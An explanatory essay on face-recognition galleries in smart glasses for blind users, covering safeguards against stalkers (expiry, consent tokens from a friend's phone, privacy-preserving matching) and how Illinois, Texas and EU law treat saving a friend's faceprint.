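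The rules about enrollment work best against people who have no access to the target. OrCam's long procedure requires the person being enrolled to turn her head on request for half a minute. A man could hardly get a stranger on a bus to do this, but he could get his girlfriend to. The rules also depend on each other. Refusing imported photos only slows secret enrollment slightly if the app accepts a photo held up to the camera. The burden is greatest for blind users with distant families. A grandmother couldn't save her grandson's face before he visits from abroad unless he could enroll himself on his own phone.

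A cap on the number of saved faces does almost nothing against stalking, because a stalker needs to save only one face and any useful device must allow at least that. The cap makes the device less useful to someone who wants to recognize every patient of a clinic, and it also means the device gives fewer wrong names. OrCam doesn't present its limit as a safety measure.

Expiry is more useful against former partners. If every enrollment lasts a year and relationships end at random times within it, a former partner's device would still recognize the other person for an average of six months after the breakup. With a six-month limit, the average falls to three months. But a blind user with 50 friends would then have to arrange about two renewals a week instead of one, so designers should make renewal as easy as possible.

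Of the designs in the table, leaving out the sighting log seems to offer the best trade-off between safety and usefulness. Freed and colleagues propose that companies hold safety reviews in which an engineer examines each new feature from an abuser's point of view. They give the example of an app that shows the user's recent locations on its opening page, which would help an abuser and perhaps matter little to the user. Showing "last seen Tuesday, 8:10, Central Station" beside each saved name would fail such a review for the same reason. Without the log, a blind user can still hear who is present. People with memory problems would lose more, but they could make a note of an important meeting themselves.

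Naming people only on request would hurt blind users much more, because a person who can't see who has arrived doesn't know when to ask. Timed sessions would be a reasonable compromise. For example, the wearer could start recognition at the door of a party and the device could stop it after two hours. A stalker could keep restarting recognition, so the app should also give names only as speech and not send alerts to the phone or to other apps. A distance limit such as PeopleLens's four meters would make it harder to watch someone from across a street.

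Deleting unmatched faces protects people who aren't targets yet. If the device keeps those faces, as the NameTag code apparently did, a wearer who becomes obsessed with someone in June could search for where she was in May. A blind user who learns a name only at the end of a conversation could ask the person to look at the glasses again if the face has already been deleted.

Notifying people when they are recognized can reveal the wearer's location. If Anna's phone received a message each time the guest's glasses recognized her, she would learn where he was. If he had enrolled 50 friends, he would be reporting his movements to 50 people. A monthly reminder that his glasses can recognize her, without times or places, would still give her a chance to object but reveal much less about him.

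The glasses must not announce that someone has withdrawn permission to be recognized. Freed and colleagues warn that removing spyware can provoke worse violence by cutting off an abuser's access. If the glasses announced "Anna has withdrawn her permission", a violent partner would know at once. If they just stopped saying her name, he might assume for a while that they had failed to recognize her. But an honest blind friend who no longer heard her name could think for weeks that Anna was avoiding the choir. She could tell him herself, or the app could let her choose whether to inform him.

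### A permission issued by the friend's phone

Several of these safeguards become easier if the enrolled person's phone takes part. No product seems to work this way, but researchers have built and tested most of the components, usually for systems that blur people in photographs.

Suppose the guest asks Anna at the party whether his glasses may learn her face. He holds his phone near hers, and her phone shows his name and a request to let his glasses announce her. If she agrees, she unlocks her phone and takes a few live pictures of herself, from which the phone computes a faceprint. It encrypts the faceprint and sends it to his phone, along with a permission that lets his device say "Anna" for one month. The permission carries a digital signature, a code that his phone can check but can't forge.

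When the guest meets Anna again, his phone checks the permission, unlocks her faceprint, compares it with the face in view and says her name. At the end of the month, Anna's phone prompts her to renew. If she ignores the prompt, his phone deletes the faceprint. If she withdraws permission earlier, his phone deletes it as soon as it next goes online. If his phone stays offline, it can recognize her only until the month ends.

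A man who has downloaded Anna's portrait can't enroll her, because he has no permission from her phone. Unlike a labeled photo, that permission is evidence of her consent. Friends, rather than the blind user, would have to renew their permissions by each answering one question a month.

The design still relies on the guest's phone to delete the faceprint, and an altered app could keep it. *I-Pic* (Aditya, Sen and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by never giving the photographer's device the faceprints of the people around it.

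I-Pic was a camera system for phones and tablets. People gave about 15 portraits each to an online agent, a service they trusted to hold their face data, and chose whether cameras should show or blur them. Their phones broadcast that choice over Bluetooth in encrypted form. When somebody took a picture, the camera computed a list of 128 numbers, v, for each face. The agent held a matching list, w, learned from the portraits. Their similarity was the sum of products

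P = w · v = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Neither side was allowed to see the other's list, so the software did the multiplication on encrypted numbers. The agent also added a secret random number R, which meant that the camera's side saw only P + R. The two sides then used a garbled circuit, a method by which two computers calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. It released a key K under this rule:

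output = K if P + R > E + R, and otherwise 0

Here E is the threshold. Because R appears on both sides, the rule tests whether P is greater than E. For example, with P = 0.7, E = 0.5 and R = 40, the comparison is 40.7 > 40.5, so the camera gets the key. It can then read the person's choice and show or blur the face. If there is no match, the camera learns nothing about the person.

For a blind user, the key could unlock a name instead. Anna's agent would release "Anna" only to the guest's device, and only when she was in front of it. If she withdrew her consent, the agent would stop answering, and the guest would have no faceprint to misuse. However, every recognition would need a connection and cooperation from her side. I-Pic did its matching in the background after the photographer had seen the picture, but a blind user needs the name before Anna has walked past.

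Aditya and colleagues tested I-Pic on 687 faces in 120 pictures, after assigning preferences to many people who hadn't registered. The system violated 14 percent of the preferences, mainly because it failed to detect faces and so left them visible. That error would do less harm in a naming system, where an undetected face would go unnamed, but a false match would still give the guest the wrong name.

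I-Pic also relied on photographers' courtesy. In a survey of 227 volunteers, over 96 percent said they cared about bystanders' privacy when taking pictures, and Aditya and colleagues decided not to try to stop determined photographers, who could use another camera. A stalker can't be expected to show that courtesy, so the design can protect Anna only from devices that follow it. Many abusers rely on ordinary menus, so the design would still be worthwhile if the large manufacturers adopted it.

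### Permission by radio, without a face

Anna's phone could also announce her directly. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes a system in which a bystander uses a hand gesture, a blinking LED or an ultra-wideband tag to tell a nearby camera whether to blur or show their face. Ultra-wideband is a kind of radio, already in some phones, that can measure the distance and direction of another device. Nobody has to register a faceprint. The camera checks that the signal comes from about the same place as the face, so one person can't easily signal for another.

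The guest's glasses could use the same information to say "Anna, three meters, two o'clock" without recognizing any face. This would be the only safeguard for live recognition that removes the need to compute strangers' faceprints. If Anna turned the signal off, she would disappear from his device immediately.

The gesture took effect in about 0.16 seconds but worked only within three meters, while the radio tag took about two seconds. A two-second delay hardly matters at a party, but two people walking toward each other in a corridor at 1.4 meters a second each would be 5.6 meters closer in that time and might already have passed.

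*Opt-in Camera* (2024) describes a surveillance camera that records only people who carry a small radio tag as proof of consent. A separate tag like this would also create a new risk, because somebody could slip it into a woman's bag, where it would reveal her presence against her will, much like a hidden tracker. A phone she has to unlock is better evidence that she agreed.

Other recent protocols use a trusted intermediary, as the face-blurring system in *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* does. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole body because software can also recognize people by how they walk. In one test, a trained system picked the right person from unprotected body movements 90 percent of the time, so a ban on saving faces would not stop every way of watching for someone. Its service releases a key only for one person and one stretch of video, and a naming system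 could similarly grant permission for a single evening.

MIRAGE is far from ready for live use. The test hardware needed more than 20 seconds to protect a ten-second clip, and Umair and colleagues didn't test the consent procedure. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proposals that reuse people's earlier preferences, respond when the situation changes, and let people withdraw. These would spare Anna from answering the same question at every party. The survey also notes that *Mind the Gap* (2026) found differences between what wearers are willing to do and what bystanders expect. A protocol that suits one group may not suit the other.

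### When the friend has no such phone, or doesn't control it

Permission given through a phone protects someone only if she controls the phone. Twenty participants in the New York study described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts. An abuser like this could approve the request himself or force his partner to do it. If the phone renewed permissions automatically, it would keep renewing them after he took it from her. Renewal should therefore require Anna to confirm with her face or passcode, and she should be able to cancel all permissions from a new phone. These measures still wouldn't help a woman whose partner stands beside her while she confirms.

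Accepting permission only from phones would also exclude many honest friends. Anna's grandfather may have a simple phone, a child may have none, and a colleague's battery may be empty. If ten of a blind user's 50 friends couldn't give permission this way, he would lose a fifth of his gallery, possibly including the people he most wants to recognize.

The device could offer them live enrollment on the wearer's phone, with instructions to turn the head, a spoken yes, and expiry after one month. Stalkers would choose this route too, so its checks have to be strict. A limit of ten people enrolled this way wouldn't stop a stalker, because he needs to enroll only one. A check that reliably rejects pictures on paper or on a screen would stop him if he couldn't get his target to cooperate, and the short expiry would limit how long a former partner could keep using an old enrollment.

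Friends without a phone would also need a way to withdraw before the month ends. The device could give each of them a printed code to enter on a website or read out to a helpline, and a blind friend would need the code in braille or as a recording. Someone who lost the code, or never received one because they were enrolled secretly, would have to ask the wearer or wait for the permission to expire.

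## What the law requires when a user saves someone else's face

A permission that Anna signs on her own phone would come close to what Illinois requires from a company that collects her faceprint. Other laws require less formal consent, and some may not apply to the company if the faceprint never leaves the user's phone.

Suppose Ruth, who is blind, saves her friend Anna's face in an app. The app might keep Anna's faceprint on Ruth's phone and do all the matching there. Alternatively, the app's maker might keep the faceprint on its server, and Ruth's phone would send camera pictures there for matching. Ruth hears the same name in both cases, but the company's legal position is very different.

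### Illinois: a written release from the friend

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "face geometry" but not photographs, though judges have allowed claims about faceprints that companies computed from photographs. Before a private entity obtains Anna's faceprint, it must tell her in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and get a written release from her. Ruth can't give that release on Anna's behalf by accepting the app's terms of service.

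An entity that possesses faceprints must also publish a policy on when it destroys them. It must destroy them by the time the original purpose ends or three years after the person's last interaction with the entity, whichever comes first. For a company with a server, this deadline works much like the expiry dates proposed as a safeguard against stalking. Anna may see Ruth every week but have no contact with the company after she signs, so the company would be wise to ask for her consent again within three years.

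The Act counts any individual as a private entity and has no exception for household use or disability. Its plain wording requires Ruth herself to get Anna's written release and to publish a policy on how long she will keep Anna's face. No such lawsuit between friends seems to have been reported, and a court might well look for a way to avoid such an odd result. But the same wording could let a woman directly sue a former partner who had secretly saved her face.

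Anna wouldn't have to prove the faceprint had harmed her. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of the Act was enough. A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher, plus legal fees.

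For a time, these sums could be owed for every scan, because the same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that a new claim arose each time the restaurant chain scanned an employee's fingerprint without a valid release. White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion, although the court noted that judges have discretion over damages. If the company's server had recognized Anna twice a week for a year, her claim at $1,000 per scan could have reached $104,000.

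In August 2024, Illinois amended the Act so that a person whose data is collected repeatedly by the same method can recover damages only once. Anna's claim for the year would now be $1,000. The amendment also allows electronic signatures on written releases, so Anna can sign on a phone. The risk to a company remains large because many people can sue together. If 1,000 users in Illinois each saved 50 different friends without releases, damages would total $50 million for negligence and $250 million for recklessness.

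### Who possesses a faceprint that stays on the phone?

These duties fall on the company only if it collects or possesses the faceprint. It clearly does if the faceprint is on its server. If the faceprint is only on Ruth's phone, that depends on how much control a court thinks the company has through its software.

In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appellate court sided with Apple. The plaintiffs had set up Apple devices to unlock with their own fingerprints or faces, and the court held that Apple neither collected nor possessed this data. Users chose whether to turn the features on, the data stayed on their devices, and they could delete it. Apple had written the software, but the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Apple kept the data on its own servers.

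*Hazlitt v. Apple* went the other way, at least at an early stage. The case was about Apple's Photos app, which groups pictures by the people in them. The plaintiffs said that the app made faceprints automatically, that users couldn't turn this off, and that Apple therefore controlled the data even on a customer's phone. In 2020 and 2021, a federal trial judge in southern Illinois declined to dismiss the main claims because she found these allegations plausible enough to proceed, but she did not decide whether they were true.

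Ruth deliberately enrolls Anna in the app and can delete her data, as the users in *Barnett* could with their own. But the face belongs to somebody else, as many of the faces in a photo library do, and Anna can't delete the data herself. A company could weaken its position by adding new uses for saved faces through an update, because it would then look more like it controls the data. Microsoft added such a use when Seeing AI began to name saved people in photo descriptions.

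Later rulings mostly favor the developer. *Barnett* came after both *Hazlitt* rulings, and federal judges applying state law normally follow a state appellate court unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), a federal judge in Chicago dismissed claims about a photo app that made faceprints on customers' devices, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Samsung had access to them. The Illinois Supreme Court doesn't appear to have settled the question. For now, a company that never receives Anna's faceprint is probably safe, but it would be safer if it got her signed consent.

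### Strangers' faceprints in Illinois

Strangers who walk past Ruth can't sign a release as Anna can. They would need to only if a faceprint that exists for a fraction of a second counts under the Act.

*Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) is the closest case. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software computed a list of numbers for each face in a new picture, compared the list with users' saved faceprints, and then discarded it. A federal appeals court in California, applying Illinois law, held that the Act could protect people without accounts. But it found that these temporary lists couldn't identify Zellmer and so weren't biometric identifiers.

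The ruling would help both versions of Ruth's app if the app erased unmatched faceprints at once, but much less if it kept them, as the dormant NameTag code did. The ruling also doesn't bind Illinois courts, which could read the Act more broadly.

### Texas and the Facebook settlements

Texas law regulates faceprints only when someone captures them for a commercial purpose, so Ruth can save Anna's face for private use without breaking it. A company has to inform Anna first and get her consent, which doesn't have to be in writing. It must also destroy the faceprint within a reasonable time, and generally no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. Only the state's attorney general, not Anna, can sue the company under this law, for up to $25,000 per violation.

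Under an amendment in force since January 2026, a company can't treat the mere existence of Anna's picture online as her consent, unless she made the picture public herself. That exception is awkward for assistive apps, because the amendment protects Anna less if a stalker enrolls her with a portrait from her own public profile than if somebody else had posted the portrait.

The two largest settlements with Facebook were about tag suggestions. In Illinois, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to users whose faceprints it had made and stored without written releases. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 expected each of the roughly 1.6 million claimants to receive at least $345. In Texas, Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years. Biometric Update reports that Google reached a $1.3 billion settlement with Texas in 2025 that also covered location tracking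 and private browsing.

Neither Facebook settlement decided how the law treats a small gallery, but the amounts were large enough that a company might avoid storing friends' faces in these two states even if it thinks it could win in court.

### Ring's Familiar Faces, and where Amazon withheld it

Amazon did this with Familiar Faces, a feature for its Ring doorbell cameras that it launched in the United States in December 2025. A camera's owner can save up to 50 faces with names, and then gets a notification that names the person at the door. Amazon matches the faces on its servers, much like the server version of Ruth's app, and the feature would be just as useful for a blind person at home.

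At launch, Amazon withheld Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, which bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops. Google had earlier kept a similar feature on its Nest cameras out of Illinois. Amazon left Familiar Faces off by default and said it would delete unnamed faces after 30 days. EFF objected that the camera still scans everyone who comes to the door, including people who have not consented, such as delivery workers and children selling cookies.

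A law that requires consent can therefore lead a company to withdraw the function instead of asking, perhaps partly because of the effort involved. Anna could sign a release in a minute, but Amazon would have to get one from every friend of every customer, and a delivery worker would be scanned before anyone could ask. A blind person in Chicago loses the use of a face gallery even though everyone in it might have agreed.

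Seeing AI apparently remained available in Illinois, since The Chicago Lighthouse teaches users to save faces with it. If the app matches faces on the phone, Microsoft has a defense under *Barnett* that Amazon does not have because of its design.

### The European Union: explicit consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats a faceprint used to identify someone as biometric data. Article 9 prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies. For a friend's face, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which means Anna has to clearly state that she agrees to this particular use. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it has to be as easy as giving it.

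EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from a European network of digital rights groups, contrasts two uses of face recognition at opposite ends of the range in EU law. People generally accept it for unlocking their own phone, but not for tracking them as they walk through a public space. Ruth's gallery is somewhere between the two. But regulators don't seem inclined to treat consumer apps more leniently. Spain's regulator gave a face template in a consumer identity app the full protection of Article 9, according to an industry body quoted in Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*.

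The law can apply to a saved face even if no name is attached. Italy's regulator fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over records that the company had called anonymous. Each patient had a persistent code that allowed the person to be tracked over time, according to the decision as summarized by Europrivacy (2026). By the same logic, a stranger's face saved under the label "bus" is still personal data.

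In the server version, the company can't just take Ruth's word that Anna agreed. In October 2026, the Norwegian regulator fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million for relying on invalid consent that the dating app Grindr said it had collected. Europrivacy summarizes the regulator's view that each company responsible for the data must check the consent independently. The case concerned advertising, but the data, like faceprints, fell under Article 9, so a company that uses a "my friend agrees" checkbox should take the decision seriously.

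### The household exemption and the camera on František Ryneš's house

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". If this exemption covers Ruth, she needs no legal basis for saving Anna's face on her phone, and neither Anna nor a stranger has a claim against her under the GDPR. If it doesn't cover her, she has the duties of a controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data.

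In the leading case on cameras, from 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that using a camera that covers even part of a public space isn't a purely household activity. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had mounted a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on it. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, he gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects complained about the camera. The court said Ryneš's wish to protect his family and property could still count in his favor.

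Ruth's camera also points outward at people in public, and it computes their faceprints as well as filming them. This is the best reason to deny her the exemption. But Ryneš's camera recorded continuously onto a hard disk, whereas her app might keep nothing about strangers. In the same judgment, the court accepted that a private address book is a household matter even though it holds other people's details. A gallery of friends resembles an address book when it is only stored on the phone, but is more like Ryneš's camera when Ruth uses it in the street.

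The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) returned to the question in its non-binding *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026. The statement accepts that the exemption covers a wearer who shares a photo only with a friend or uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context. It adds that regulators must interpret the exemption narrowly and case by case, citing *Ryneš*. None of its examples of household use involves face recognition.

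The statement lists disability aid among the ordinary uses of smart glasses but doesn't create a separate rule for it. Describing the street to a blind wearer seems at least as personal a use as translation. Face recognition is harder to treat as personal, because the EDPB warns that combining it with smart glasses poses a high risk to people's rights in public spaces.

The exemption clearly doesn't cover work. If Ruth uses her glasses to recognize colleagues or clients in her job, she or her employer has to comply with the GDPR in full. Her colleagues' consent may also be invalid, because EU regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. A colleague can refuse more easily if Ruth asks personally than if the personnel department sends an email.

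### When the manufacturer is responsible

The exemption doesn't cover the company behind Ruth's app, even if it covers Ruth. The EDPB says the maker of the glasses or the provider of a linked service is a controller when it decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is processed. Its example is an AI provider that analyzes a camera image showing other people to answer the wearer's question. Such a company shouldn't rely on the wearer to inform those people.

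The server version easily fits that description. In the phone-only version, the company chooses what the software does but never handles the data, and the statement gives no example of such a case. The company could reasonably argue that selling the software doesn't make it a controller, as in *Barnett*. That argument would be weaker if the company collected diagnostics that included faces or kept a backup of the gallery that it could read.

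For strangers, the server version looks close to unlawful on the EDPB's reading of the GDPR. The board's 2020 guidelines on video cameras describe a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when an important guest arrives. Although these guests have all given explicit consent, the board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest the camera scans has consented too. The important guests correspond to enrolled people, and the other guests to bystanders.

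The same reasoning would apply to Ruth if she lost the household exemption. She couldn't get explicit consent from everyone on a street, so without the exemption she might not be able to use the app outdoors at all. A court might accept the argument that the software only checks whether strangers are Anna and doesn't try to identify them. Zellmer lost his case in California partly because of a similar argument, but the hotel example suggests that European regulators would reject it.

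Companies can't realistically rely on bystanders' consent. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the board expects companies to struggle to obtain it and doesn't accept consent given after a recording. The board is also skeptical of companies relying on their "legitimate interests", especially if they use the footage for AI training or other purposes the wearer didn't ask for.

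A legitimate interest wouldn't be enough to justify using faceprints, because that also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception lets the EU or a member state pass a law allowing this use for a substantial public interest, with safeguards. A parliament could in principle pass such a law for assistive devices and require local matching and immediate deletion of unmatched faces. That would give blind users more certainty than the household exemption does and let lawmakers set the conditions openly.

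The GDPR may change. Member states have backed amendments that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). The amendments would also drop an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. These changes matter more for pictures that a wearer sends to a describer than for the faceprints in a private gallery.

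The reform also covers biometric authentication, in which people prove who they are. At the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026) in February, the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed a proposed exception for when the individual has sole control of the data. Anna's faceprint on Ruth's phone wouldn't qualify, because Ruth controls it. A design in which Anna's own phone or agent held the faceprint and released only her name would come closer, but it would still do more than let Anna log in to something herself.

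### Is a gallery of friends "remote biometric identification"?

The EU's AI Act defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act bans real-time use of such systems in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions. This ban doesn't apply to Ruth because she isn't the police. But other systems that meet the definition can count as high-risk, which would impose many duties on the manufacturer.

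The definition, read literally, fits Ruth's app well. The gallery is a reference database, even if it holds only 50 people. The camera works from several meters away, and a friend across the street does nothing to be recognized. Anna took an active part when she posed for enrollment, but the definition seems to be about the moment of identification. Strangers take no active part at any stage.

There are also good arguments against including it. The Act's introductory text says these systems typically scan several people at once to make identifying them much easier, which suggests crowd surveillance rather than a device for recognizing friends. If Anna moves to help the camera recognize her, as children did with PeopleLens, she is arguably involved. An app that names people only when they stand within two meters and face the wearer would be easier to defend than one that scans a station.

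The duties for high-risk systems also fit an assistive gallery badly. The manufacturer would have to design the system so that a professional user doesn't act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. That is sensible when police are about to stop a suspect, but not when a blind office worker wants to say hello to someone in a corridor. The system would also have to log each period of use and the pictures that led to a match, even though leaving out such a log is one of the best protections against stalking.

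These consequences suggest that the lawmakers weren't thinking of such devices, but that doesn't change the definition they wrote. Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, did think of blind people. In his response, *AI proposal*, he wrote that he didn't want to ban use by visually impaired people. A politician's remark from before the law existed gives a manufacturer little protection. Ruth doesn't have the duties of a professional user under the Act, because they don't apply to purely personal activity, but the manufacturer has no such exemption.

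A describer that guesses at moods may fall under another part of the Act, which bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. Reporting a visible smile doesn't count as emotion recognition, so a describer used at Ruth's office should be able to say that someone is smiling, but it might not be allowed to say that they look happy.

### What European governments and others proposed in 2026

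On 27 November 2026, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain asked in a joint paper for more clarity on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply to camera glasses. Biometric Update reports that the five countries want particular scrutiny of face recognition, but that they also recognized the value of the glasses to people with visual impairments and didn't propose an EU-wide ban.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, answered at a meeting of ministers on 1 December that some biometric features in glasses could be illegal. She named remote biometric identification as one category they might fall into. Soares reports that she was confident in the existing rules and believed the benefits for people with disabilities don't exempt the devices from EU law. She didn't say whether a private gallery meets the AI Act's definition.

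| Who | What they proposed or planned | Position on disabled users |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's parliament, 2 September | Ban on smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools | No exception reported |
| EDPB, 13 October | Non-binding guidance on existing law | Lists disability aid as a use, with no separate rule |
| Irish parliamentary committee, 10 November | Ban on glasses that can record covertly without consent | Acknowledges the benefits for accessibility |
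| Five EU governments, 27 November | Common European approach | Names visual impairment as a legitimate use |
| Virkkunen, 1 December | Warning about biometric features | Benefits don't exempt the devices from the law |
| Norway's government | Temporary ban on AI glasses in certain places | No exception reported |
| Australia's government | Possible ban on camera glasses in government workplaces | No exception reported |

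The Irish proposal, which is a committee recommendation and not law, is the broadest. Its effect on Ruth would depend on what "covert recording" means. Nearly any camera glasses could record covertly if the wearer could cover the light, but a device that compares faces without saving pictures might not count as recording. According to Biometric Update, the committee also cited Meta's plans for face recognition, so it may have wanted the ban to cover such devices too.

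The bans planned for Norway and Australia, which Reuters reported in November, would apply only in certain places. They could still affect a blind person badly if they include the places where she most needs help. A blind passenger uses glasses to read platform signs, and a blind civil servant in Australia might use them to read paper documents or find a colleague. Many countries admit guide dogs where other dogs are banned. A venue could make a similar exception for glasses, though staff can recognize a working guide dog more easily than they can tell which wearer of ordinary-looking glasses is blind.

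The Dutch regulator wants venue owners to ban camera glasses through their house rules, and considers recording people in public with internet-connected ones "almost always prohibited", according to Pragya's *Secret recording, AI errors and privacy risks*. The regulator had said earlier that any general ban must take blind people into account, but a café's house rules might not.

Buyers may not know about these legal requirements. On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organizations sued Ray-Ban, alleging that it didn't tell buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. Most bystanders don't understand the warning light either. Soares cites a study by the German group HateAid in which 61 percent of adults didn't recognize the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. The case against Meta in Amsterdam may clarify what a manufacturer owes bystanders when its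 assistant processes their pictures, but not the legal status of a private face gallery, because Meta's glasses don't have one.

### What is settled for Ruth and Anna

| Question | Faceprint only on Ruth's phone | Faceprint on the company's server |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company get Anna's consent in Illinois? | Probably not, after *Barnett* | Yes, in writing |
| Must Ruth get it in Illinois? | Yes on the plain wording, but untested | The same |
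| Must the company get it in Texas? | Unsettled | Yes, but not in writing |
| Must Ruth get it in Texas? | Not for private use | The same |
| Must the company get it in the EU? | Unsettled if it never handles the data | Yes, explicitly |
| Must Ruth get it in the EU? | Probably not at home; unsettled in the street; yes at work | The same |
| Do strangers have to agree? | Probably not in Illinois; in the EU, it depends on the household exemption | Probably not in Illinois if deletion is immediate; yes in the EU, on the EDPB's reading |
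| Is the app high-risk under the AI Act? | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The company can resolve most of the uncertainty about Anna by asking her directly. The permission request on her phone, which would make secret enrollment harder, could also name the company and collect her electronic signature. If the company also published a deletion policy and made consent as easy to withdraw as to give, it would meet much of what Illinois, Texas and the EU require, whether the faceprint is on the phone or on the server. Anna's consent would not cover strangers, so a company that wants to sell the app in Europe has a strong legal reason to keep the matching on Ruth's phone.
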